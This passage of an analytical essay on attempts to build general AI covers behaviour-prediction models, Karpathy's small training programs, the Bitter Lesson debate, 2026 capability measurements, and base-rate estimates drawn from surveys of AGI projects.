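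Predicting the next choice is also easier than it sounds. Suppose a participant picks between two slot machines a hundred times and repeats the previous choice 80 per cent of the time. The rule "same again" then predicts 80 per cent of the choices without using any information about the machines. Centaur does far more than this, but it is corrected at every step by the person's real choices. A simulated participant would have to continue from its own earlier choices, and small errors could add up. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) rightly holds that such a model would count as a simulator only if it generated whole sequences of behaviour that rich tests could not distinguish from those of a real individual or group.

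A program can predict people's choices perfectly and still be bad at the tasks those people are doing. To imitate a weak chess player, for example, a program has to predict the player's blunders, and a strong program that plays far better will predict that player badly. Even a program that correctly predicts nine in ten of a grandmaster's moves could lose most of its games, because one very bad move is often enough to lose. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence of ability unless the errors are harmless as well as rare.

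Centaur is not a short program either. Its 70 billion numbers would take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers. The older psychological models it beat often have only a handful of adjustable numbers, and a psychologist can explain why one of them predicts that a gambler will switch machines. Researchers may be able to find better small models by looking for choices that Centaur predicts and the existing ones don't, but the theory would then consist of the small models.

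### A thousand interviews

Centaur learned what people in general tend to choose, while Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried something closer to copying particular people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), they interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model one person's transcript and asked it to answer questions as that person would. The language model is the same for everyone, so only the transcript makes its answers resemble one person's rather than another's.

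The researchers tested the agents on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. People don't always give the same answer twice, so each participant answered the questions again two weeks later. The headline measure compares the agent with this repeat performance:

normalised accuracy = (how often the agent matches the person) / (how often the person matches their own earlier answers)

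If someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers when asked again and the agent gets 68 per cent right, the normalised accuracy is 68/80 = 85 per cent. The agents averaged this normalised accuracy, as *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) also reports, but that doesn't mean they got 85 per cent of the answers right.

The average hides large differences between questions. These results are for agents that ran on GPT-4o. The correlation measures how well the agents distinguished people with different views, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

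| Question | Agent matches person | Normalised accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the country spend too much, too little or the right amount on space? | 33% | 45% | 0.17 |
| The same, for health | 70% | 91% | 0.36 |
| Do you expect another world war within ten years? | 51% | 62% | 0.15 |
| Are most men better suited emotionally to politics than most women? | 78% | 88% | 0.28 |
| Do you live in the same place as when you were 16? | 75% | 85% | 0.72 |

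On the question about space, the agents did no better than guessing at random among the three answers. They did well on the question about men and politics, but the low correlation suggests that this was mostly because a large majority of people give the same answer. An agent that always gave the popular answer would score well without any information about the person. The agents told people apart best on where they had lived, which many participants had probably mentioned in the interview.

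*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* describes a model that predicts people's answers from the groups they belong to, without interviews. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for an ordinary statistical model based on demographics. Predicting no difference would have scored 50. Predicting a group's average is much easier than predicting each member's answers, but the result shows that quite simple methods already capture a good deal of what surveys measure.

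The interview-based agents come closest to the idea of a short description of one person, though they are very rough copies of a particular brain. A two-hour transcript is tens of kilobytes of plain text, thousands of times less than Landauer's estimate. It can't contain most of what the person knows, so the agent has to make up any personal fact she didn't mention.

They can still hold a fluent conversation, follow instructions and answer questions the researchers never anticipated. All of these abilities come from the language model rather than the transcript, and the model learned them from text by a very large number of other people.

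## Language models: short training code and billions of learned numbers

The developers of a language model write a learning program, as Turing proposed for his child machine, and train it on text. They don't write down what the model knows or scan anyone's brain. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has spent years reducing the learning program to its essentials. His *microgpt* (Karpathy, 2026) is 200 lines of Python that train a tiny language model on about 32,000 first names and then make up new ones. He says the file contains the whole algorithm, and everything else in a large system is there for efficiency.

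### One training step

Karpathy's program trains by repeating the same step a thousand times, each time with a different name. With "emma", the step goes like this:

1. The program turns the text into tokens, the units the model works with. Here there are 27 of them, one for each letter and a marker for the start or end of a name. "Emma" becomes the marker, e, m, m, a, and the marker again.
2. At each position, the model sees only the tokens so far and gives every possible next token a score. The program converts the 27 scores into probabilities.
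3. The program compares the probabilities with the token that really came next and calculates the error, called the loss.
4. It works out how the loss would change if each of the model's numbers went up slightly, and moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The model turns tokens into scores with a fixed series of multiplications and additions. Each token first becomes a list of 16 numbers. A stage called attention then compares the current position with the earlier ones and brings in information from those that seem most relevant. At the second "m" of "emma", for example, it might draw on the "e" because it is a recent vowel. A small network then processes the result and produces the scores. Karpathy wrote these operations, but not the 4,192 parameters that determine what they do. The parameters start as random numbers.

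If *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + ... + exp(*s*₂₇))

and the loss for one prediction is

*L* = −ln *p*(correct token)

The loss is 0 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

Take the prediction after "e", where the correct token is "m". An untrained model scores all 27 tokens about equally, so "m" gets a probability of 1/27, or 0.037, and the loss is 3.30. Calculus gives the effect of each score on the loss. For a wrong token it equals the token's probability, here 0.037, and for the correct one it is the probability minus 1, here −0.963. Suppose a parameter *w* adds to the score of "m" by multiplying an internal value of 0.8. Its effect on the loss is −0.963 × 0.8 = −0.77, so with a step size of 0.01,

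*w*(new) = *w* − 0.01 × (−0.77) = *w* + 0.0077

The program does this for every parameter, including those in earlier stages. It finds all the effects in a single backward pass through the calculation, using a method called backpropagation. If a few such steps raised the score of "m" by 0.48 and lowered the other 26 by 0.02, the probability of "m" would rise from 3.7 to 6.0 per cent and the loss would fall to 2.82. Karpathy's program averages the loss over all the predictions in a name before adjusting the parameters, and it uses a refinement called Adam, which adapts the size of each parameter's step to that parameter's recent history.

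After a thousand steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the average loss is around 2.37, which means the typical probability of the correct token is about 9 per cent. To invent a name, the program starts from the marker, picks the next letter at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the name and repeats until it picks the marker again. It produced "kamon", "karai" and "vialan", along with ordinary names such as "anna".

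The loss also measures description length. An efficient code can store a token of probability *p* in −log₂ *p* bits, so a loss of 2.37 means about 3.4 bits per token, against 4.75 for blind guessing. Training therefore searches for parameters that shorten the description of the text, although the parameters also take up space.

### Code length and parameter count

Karpathy's 200 lines are enough for a model that generates names. His earlier *nanoGPT* reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, in about four days on eight graphics chips. Its description lists about 300 lines each for the model and the training loop, while *REPO · NANOGPT*, a reader's notes on the code, counts about 330 and 336. A later program, nanochat, also turns the trained model into a simple chatbot that people can use through a web page. It has around 8,000 lines and costs about $100 to run,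 according to *nanochat* (Willison, 2025).

| Program | Lines of code | What it trains | Parameters | Size at 4 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 | An inventor of names | 4,192 | 17 kilobytes |
| nanoGPT | 600 to 670 | The smallest GPT-2 | 124 million | 500 megabytes |
| nanochat | About 8,000 | A basic chatbot | 561 million | 2.2 gigabytes |

nanoGPT's code is about 27 kilobytes at 40 characters a line, so the model it trains is nearly 20,000 times larger. The code hardly grows with the model, because a few settings determine the model's size. The main settings for the smallest GPT-2 are 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer, a list of 768 numbers for each token, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum length of 1,024 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and much the same design.

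nanoGPT uses PyTorch, a library with far more code than nanoGPT itself, so 600 lines understates what actually runs. But microgpt uses no such library, and its version of backpropagation is a single short class, which suggests that the library mostly supplies speed. The difference is enormous. If the work grows in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, microgpt's method would need some 80,000 years on a laptop to take the smallest GPT-2 once through ten billion tokens. Programmers could have typed out a program of this length in the 1960s, but they had neither the computers to run it nor the text to train it on.

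The text is part of what makes the finished model. Karpathy had compared training to compiling in a 2017 essay, *Software 2.0*, which Willison later quoted on his blog. In ordinary software, people write source code, and a compiler turns it into a program the machine can run. With neural networks, the dataset and the network's design play the part of the source code, and training turns them into the finished parameters. The random starting values also matter, so

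*K*(model) ≤ |training code| + |training text| + |random starting values|

If an ordinary program can generate the starting values, a short seed number can replace them. The training text is then by far the largest part of the description. For large models, the text is usually bigger than the parameters, so the parameters are the shorter description. A short training program therefore doesn't show that intelligence has a short description, because the program doesn't include the text.

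### Nielsen's thousand lines

In Neural Networks and Deep Learning, Nielsen doubted that anyone would find a thousand-line program in any programming language, or a "really easily-described neural network", that implements AI. He used "intelligence" to mean thinking ability that matches or exceeds a person's.

He has been right about the finished program by a wide margin. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million learned numbers, yet its text stops being coherent after a few sentences. The model takes up four times the storage Turing thought a machine would need to pass his test.

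The prediction is less secure if one counts only the code that people write. The design of a large language model is easy to describe, and Karpathy says none of the many changes between microgpt and a production system alters the core algorithm. Production systems use trillions of tokens of filtered text, a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, hundreds of billions of parameters, and thousands of chips running for months. Developers then continue training with the same method on selected conversations. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, people or programs score them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

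Even so, nobody has shown a thousand-line program training anything that meets Nielsen's standard. nanochat is eight times that length, and its $100 model got about 32 per cent on a four-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would get 25. The code that companies use for their best models is much longer still. Some of that code is there only for speed, but some is there because people have to choose the text and write the tests that score the answers. The learning rule would fit easily within a thousand lines, so Nielsen's prediction held for complete systems but not for the part that does the learning.

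Nielsen also thought researchers should act as though a very simple algorithm existed, because looking for one would lead to insight. The companies that built language models took roughly this approach, though it improved their models' abilities more than it led to insight.

### From Hillis to the Bitter Lesson

When Cyc was a few years old, some AI researchers already wanted to avoid having to understand intelligence, including W. Daniel Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 small processors. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), he discussed the hope that a large enough network of simple parts would begin to think. He called the idea seductive because it allowed for "constructing intelligence without first understanding it", but he thought it gave builders no practical guidance, since it didn't explain how to connect the parts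 or why the result would work.

Hillis thought a little understanding could achieve a lot. Physicists can't solve the equations for most turbulent flows, but they can reproduce whirlpools by simulating billions of identical particles that move along a grid at the same speed and bounce off each other like billiard balls. The particles are unrealistic in nearly every way, but it is enough that they conserve energy and their total number. The physicists still had to know that those were the properties to keep.

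His other example came closer to machine learning. He wrote a simulation of evolution that bred programs to sort numbers. After tens of thousands of generations they sorted very efficiently, but he didn't know in detail how they worked, and if the simulation had failed, he would have had little idea how to fix it. The developers of language models are somewhat better off, because they can use the loss to check whether a change helped, and researchers can now identify a few circuits in the trained networks.

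Hillis also estimated that such a machine would have to store about 10⁹ bits, give or take a factor of a hundred. Experiments suggested that people commit less than 100 bits a second to long-term memory, so a twenty-year-old who had learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day would know less than 50 billion bits, and Hillis thought the real rate was much lower. Turing and Landauer also gave a figure of 10⁹ bits. Hillis guessed that the machine would have to use much of this knowledge several times a second, reading about 10¹¹ bits each second, though he admitted that most of the evidence suggested that people work through their memories one item at a time.

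The smallest GPT-2 matches both of Hillis's figures. Its parameters total 4 × 10⁹ bits, and since it uses all of them for each token, writing 25 tokens a second means reading 10¹¹ bits a second. It is far less capable than a person, so either Hillis's figures were too low or language models store what they learn much less compactly than he assumed.

The companies that later pursued this approach wanted general intelligence from the start. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis under Hutter, and the founders have recalled that their business plan was to build the world's first AGI. DeepMind's early work used games. A system it described in 2015 learned to play 49 Atari games from only the screen and the score, with the same design and settings for each. On 29 of them, it reached at least 75 per cent of a professional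 tester's score. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, using the phrase "human-level AI". The company's 2018 charter used the term AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Neither company set out to build language models. OpenAI turned to them after finding that a network trained only to predict text also learned other abilities, and that these improved with larger networks, more text and more computing.

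Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for this approach in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that could use more computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge of the subject. Chess programs that searched deeply beat programs with grandmasters' ideas built in. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on what linguists knew about words and the human vocal tract. Each time, building in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but eventually held them back. He wrote that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

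Sutton also wrote that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", which agrees with Lenat's view that a mind contains an enormous amount. But he thought people should build in only the methods for finding and capturing that complexity, and leave the program to find it. Cyc's forty-year record fits his argument well.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that AI still relied on human ingenuity. Networks that recognise images work well partly because people designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. This is a fair correction, and attention is also a human invention. But these are a handful of general design choices, far fewer than Cyc's 30 million assertions or TacAir-Soar's 5,200 rules.

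Sutton disagreed with the many people who took language models as the lesson's greatest success. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described them as imitating what people say. A system that learns from experience acts, observes the results and corrects itself, whereas a language model has no goal in the outside world and keeps the same parameters however its conversations turn out. He thought that language models partly put human knowledge into a machine, and that systems that learned from experience would overtake them. Language models would then be another example of his lesson.

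### The training text as recorded human behaviour

Sutton's complaint is a problem for anyone who counts language models as a success for writing intelligence directly. People wrote the training text, so it records the output of human brains, and a program that learns to continue it is learning to reproduce human input-output behaviour. One could say that the developers copied the brain after all, by imitating its output instead of its cells.

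Hillis anticipated much of this. In a parable about human origins, he imagined apes who liked to mimic sounds. The sounds they repeated most survived, and over time these "songs" evolved into knowledge, customs and ways of thinking, while the apes evolved larger brains that could hold more of them. In this account, human intelligence is a partnership between the ape and its songs. Hillis thought an artificial network would play the part of the ape, and people would have to teach it human knowledge, much as they teach a child. He described the result as "a human intelligence sustained within an artificial mind".

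The objection is right that the knowledge comes from the training text. Karpathy points out that if you replace the list of names in microgpt with city names or short poems, the program will learn to produce those with no other change to the code. Without the text, it would produce almost nothing meaningful. Language models are therefore no evidence that a short program could become intelligent without human knowledge, as AIXI is meant to.

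Language models also need much more text than people do. A person who heard and read 30,000 words a day would encounter about 220 million words by the age of twenty. A trillion tokens, the low end of what production models train on, is several thousand times as many. The comparison is rough because a child also learns by seeing and touching things, but it suggests that the models' learning method is much less efficient than whatever a newborn brain has.

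Training on text is still very different from copying a brain. The text comes from millions of people and leaves out most of what went into each of them, such as what they saw and ate. It doesn't record how their brains worked at all, so nobody had to decide which details of a neuron matter. Text records facts about the world as well as human habits. For example, a table of tide times records what the sea did, and a model that predicts the table well has learned something about tides.

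Developers no longer train language models only by imitating human text. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and a correct proof or a working program scores well even if no person ever wrote it. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, starting from random moves and the rules. After three days, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A Go program can determine the winner automatically, but most work can't be checked that way. Language models therefore still get most of their range from human text, and reinforcement learning then makes them much better at tasks a computer can check.

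Karpathy thinks this kind of training has serious faults. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Dwarkesh that reinforcement learning is terrible and that everything else is much worse. His main complaint was that a long attempt gets a single score, so training encourages every step of a successful attempt, including the mistakes. Turing had seen the same limit on teaching by reward and punishment. Karpathy also said that language models can't yet learn as people do, by thinking over what they have read. A model that trains repeatedly on its own reflections tends to collapse into a narrow range of outputs.

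### What the models could do by December 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds on half of the tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. This doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do half of a person's job.

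In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), from one week to ten.

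METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement, and they did much worse. When researchers asked them to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of their designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, links this to training, since reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. It is hard to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good.

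In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the headline trend is misleading even for technical work. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, the tasks that AI completes are much shorter. At an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Naam blames the choice of tasks, because test designers need tasks that a computer can mark, and those are tidier than real work. This seems right, and METR's own results on judgement also suggest this. But it is more a reason to distrust the number of hours than the direction of the trend, since Naam still finds the systems' abilities impressive.

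ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning on the spot. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported on 3 September 2026 that Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The score cost about $26,000 to produce and used ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. With a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 99.9 per cent and needed an average of 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than people did, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) says that in December, ARC Prize's results showed a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reaching 100 per cent with a harness of this kind.

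OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and replace old material with a summary when it runs out of room. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Letting the model keep its reasoning is reasonable, since a person taking the test can remember what she was thinking a minute ago. But the finished system's abilities then depend partly on code that people wrote around the model, much as Soar's depended on its memories.

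### Whether this is AGI

OpenAI's president, Brockman, hedged his claim that AGI had arrived with Astra. At the launch, he said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that it "might be about this model". Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* says that OpenAI itself stopped short of calling Astra AGI, which is hard to reconcile with his remark.

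ARC Prize said that a near-perfect score on its test doesn't prove AGI. Its puzzles are closed worlds where the same action always has the same result, unlike real work. The business professor Ethan Mollick uses the phrase "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. Karpathy estimated in 2025 that AGI was still about ten years away.

Much of this dispute is about the definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that are better than people at most economically valuable work. Astra doesn't meet that definition, since most such work includes judgement, physical tasks or months of learning on the job. Its case is much stronger if AGI only has to work across most domains in which people can. A single model can draft a contract, repair software, prove theorems and work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and no earlier project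 came close to that range. Astra has a reasonable claim to be AGI for work done at a computer but hardly any for manual work.

### How much of their own code the models write

AI companies report that their models now write much of the code for the learner, which people once wrote themselves. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then checked. Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026. These are the companies' own counts, and the share of code written by AI doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. If a researcher spent half her time writing code and AI cut that time by 80 per cent, her work would still take 60 per cent as long as before, so she would work about 1.7 times as fast.

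METR examined Anthropic's progress from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the cause. In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

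These figures have two limitations. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the published report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The underlying index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which models do best.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants, and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress but might soon matter more. Yudkowsky's seed AI, by contrast, was supposed to understand its own design and rewrite it. A language model can edit the training code because it is short and readable, but neither the model nor its developers can rewrite billions of parameters by hand. To change what the next model knows, they still have to train it.

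## What the record of AGI projects can and cannot predict

The projects described so far are mostly famous ones, which aren't a fair sample. Many more people have tried to build general intelligence than most histories of AI mention. The base rate, meaning the share of all attempts that succeeded, seems a sensible starting point for judging the next one.

### Counting the projects

The most thorough counts of AGI projects come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, in 37 countries. Much of the increase came from searching harder, since 24 of the 39 newly listed projects had already been running in 2017.

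Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, so one that closed in 2019 still counted in 2020. Their list includes Soar, Cyc, AIXI, NARS, OpenCog and Blue Brain, along with some that appear to be one person's hobby. They excluded another 39 that claimed to work on AGI but showed little or no evidence of it.

Of the 45 projects on the 2017 list, 33 (73 per cent) were still active in 2020. Several of the others became inactive when a professor retired or moved on, and Microsoft bought one and dissolved it. Some of the people continued their work elsewhere. Alexey Potapov, for example, went on to work on OpenCog Hyperon after his project AIDEUS became inactive.

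The 2020 survey also gives a higher survival figure, 57 out of 70, after adding 25 projects that the 2017 survey had missed. That figure is probably too high. Of the 25 added projects, 24 were still running in 2020, most likely because a search in 2020 finds active projects more easily than ones that have ended.

Fifty-three of the 72 projects had roughly fifteen full-time staff or fewer, and only four had more than about fifty: Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI. The largest were over 100 times the size of the smallest.

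In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimated that there were around 300 cognitive architectures and studied 84 that had a working implementation, at least one practical use and several peer-reviewed papers. Forty-nine of these were still active. The 84 had led to more than 900 practical projects, so many of the architectures did what their builders wanted. Only a few explicitly aimed at AGI, including Soar, ACT-R, NARS and CogPrime, the design behind OpenCog.

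### One chance in seventy-four

None of the 72 projects had built AGI when the survey came out. The simplest way to turn that into a forecast is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. It assumes that every project has the same unknown chance *p* of succeeding, and that all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely before anyone sees a result.

After *n* projects have failed, each value of *p* gets a weight of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is how likely *n* failures in a row would be if that value were right. The chance that the next project succeeds is the weighted average of *p*:

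∫₀¹ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

With *s* successes, the formula becomes (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For 72 failures and no successes, it gives 1/74, or 1.4 per cent.

The 1.4 per cent is the chance that a single project succeeds. On the same assumptions, the chance that the next 72 projects all fail is 73/145, so there is about an even chance that at least one succeeds. A sceptic who quotes the 1.4 per cent as evidence that AGI is far off is therefore misusing it.

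The rule also gives an implausible 1/2 chance of success when there are no attempts on record. Someone who applied it in 1957 would have given the General Problem Solver even odds of becoming a general mind.

The estimate also depends heavily on which projects one counts:

| Projects counted | Successes | Attempts | Estimate for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cognitive architectures, by the 2016 estimate | 0 | 300 | 0.3% |
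| The 2020 survey | 0 | 72 | 1.4% |
| The 2020 survey, if OpenAI has since succeeded | 1 | 72 | 2.7% |
| Only projects that went inactive between 2017 and 2020 | 0 | 13 | 6.7% |
| Only the four largest in 2020 | 0 | 4 | 17% |
| The four largest, if OpenAI has since succeeded | 1 | 4 | 33% |

### Why the number misleads

These estimates differ by a factor of 100, and the arithmetic doesn't show which is right. The rule assumes every project has the same chance of success, but a weekend hobbyist and a company with hundreds of staff don't. The projects aren't independent either, because two projects based on one person's idea will both fail if the idea is wrong. Henry Markram started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, and Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, which is also on the list.

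Most of the projects were also unfinished. Those on the 2020 list had, by definition, been active recently, so it is too early to count them as failures. Counting only the projects that stopped would leave out Cyc, which ran for decades after missing its targets. It would also include projects that ended because a professor retired, which is not evidence about his theory.

Researchers don't agree on what would count as success. Wang notes that for some, "general" means able to solve every problem people can solve, while for others it means able to solve every computable problem, or able to try any problem the system can represent. Language models come closest to the first meaning, AIXI to the second and NARS to the third. A project can therefore make progress towards its own goal and still fail by another researcher's definition.

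Even people who share the first meaning disagree about today's systems. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Greg Brockman, before Astra came out in 2026, said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. Jensen Huang said that AGI had already arrived, but his test was whether an AI agent could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Gary Marcus, in the same article, calls language models "deeply flawed imitators". Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast* quotes an early 2026 comment in *Nature* declaring that the problem of creating AGI "has been solved". Whether the record contains any success depends on which of these people is right.

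The biggest problem with the 1.4 per cent figure is that DeepMind and OpenAI were on the same list. Someone using the rule in 2020 would have given OpenAI, which released GPT-3 that year, the same chance as every hobby project. Project size would have been a better guide, but it would also have picked out Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, neither of which produced a simulated human brain.

A list of cognitive architectures would have missed the two companies. Kotseruba and Tsotsos considered DeepMind in 2016 but left it out because its systems worked in limited domains and didn't amount to a unified model of intelligence. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded groups that only did deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to survey. Both decisions made sense, but how a survey defines an AGI project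 partly determines what its record can show.

### The cases side by side

A comparison of a few well-documented projects is more useful than a long list of obscure ones, because it shows how they differed.

| Project | What people wrote by hand | Where its knowledge came from | Computing | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Problem Solver, 1957 | A search method and a description of each task | The people who described the tasks | Early mainframes | Machines able to do any human work by 1985 (Simon) | Solved small puzzles |
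| Soar, 1982 | An architecture, plus thousands of rules for a job | Experts in each subject | Ordinary computers | No comparable date | Flew simulated aircraft; research continues |
| Cyc, 1984 | About 30 million assertions and 1,100 reasoners | Its staff | Workstations, then servers | Learning by reading from the mid-1990s (Lenat) | Commercial uses; people still checked what it read |
| Webmind and OpenCog, 1998 onwards | Several reasoning and learning methods | Databases, text, and experience in virtual worlds | Networked PCs, then servers | Human-level AGI by 2021 (Goertzel) | The parts never formed a general mind |
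| Seed AI, 2000 | Designs and part of a programming language | Planned: its builders, then itself | Never an issue | Take-off around 2008 or 2010 (Yudkowsky) | Nobody built it |
| AIXI approximation, 2009 | A short learning and planning program | Trial and error | Seconds of search per turn | None | Learned tic-tac-toe and some of Pacman |
| Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, 2005 and 2013 | Equations for cells and rules for wiring | Measurements of brain tissue | Supercomputers | A simulated human brain within about ten years (Markram) | 4.2 million simulated rat neurons |
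| Language models, late 2010s onwards | Training code, data filters and tests | Human text, then practice on scored tasks | Thousands of chips for months | AGI within a couple of years (Brockman, 2026) | Wide abilities at a computer; AGI in dispute |

Lack of money is the explanation for failure that is easiest to check. It may apply to NARS and OpenCog, but Cyc spent about $200 million and the Human Brain Project had a planned budget of about a billion euros. A shortage of money can stop a project, but money alone isn't enough for success. It helped language models a great deal because their developers could use it to get more computing and text, whereas Lenat could only use it to hire more people to type assertions into Cyc.

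A lack of computing power is a better explanation, but it applies differently to each project. If a program like the General Problem Solver has two options at each step, a computer a million times faster lets it search only 20 steps further, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Similarly, a million times more computing lets the bounded version of AIXI consider programs only 20 bits longer. These methods would be stuck even on today's machines.

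Webmind's staff tried to get software to learn language from text and gave up because the results were poor. Training GPT-3, which did learn language from text, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A hundred PCs doing a billion operations a second each, a generous figure for 2001, would have needed about 95,000 years to do that many. Webmind's learning method may also have been wrong, but nobody at the time had enough computing power to try the version that later worked.

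As an explanation, a lack of data fits the hand-written systems best, because they contained only the knowledge that people had time to write down. But Cyc couldn't have used a trillion words of text, since its reading program got only about half of its sentences right. Brain simulators lacked measurements of wiring and synapses, which nobody could make on a large enough scale. The AIXI approximation struggled because it learned so little from each new experience.

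The remaining possibility is that the ideas were wrong, which is the hardest to test because a good idea can fail for any of the other reasons. Neural networks, for example, would have looked like a disappointment to anyone judging the field by its record in 2000. Their main training method, backpropagation, was well known by the late 1980s, but deep learning took off only around 2012.

The best evidence about an idea comes from projects that grew a lot while keeping the same method. GPT-3 kept much of GPT-2's design but used far more parameters and training text, and it was much more capable. Cyc grew from 15 million assertions to 30 million without starting to learn on its own. Blue Brain's simulation grew from 31,000 neurons to 4.2 million and matched recordings of living tissue, but the larger version still couldn't do anything a rat does.

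These comparisons are rough, since Cyc's later assertions were mostly about special fields and nobody designed Blue Brain's tissue to perform tasks. They are still more informative than a count of failures. They suggest that hand-entered knowledge doesn't begin to accumulate by itself, at least at any size people have been able to fund. The record is much weaker evidence about NARS, seed AI and the AIXI approximation, because nobody has tried them at a comparable scale. Their small results give outsiders little reason to expect success, but unlike Cyc, they haven't failed a large-scale test.

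### Forecasts by leaders and by the field

The forecasts in the table have a worse record than the projects. Simon, Lenat, Goertzel and Yudkowsky all gave dates for methods they believed in, and all the dates have passed. Project leaders have reasons to be optimistic, since they need money and staff, and few people spend decades on an idea they expect to fail.

A poll of the field did better on dates. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises a study in which Seth Baum and colleagues questioned 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference, most of them active researchers. The median estimates were a 10 per cent chance of AI passing the Turing Test by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. AI Impacts notes that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about timing.

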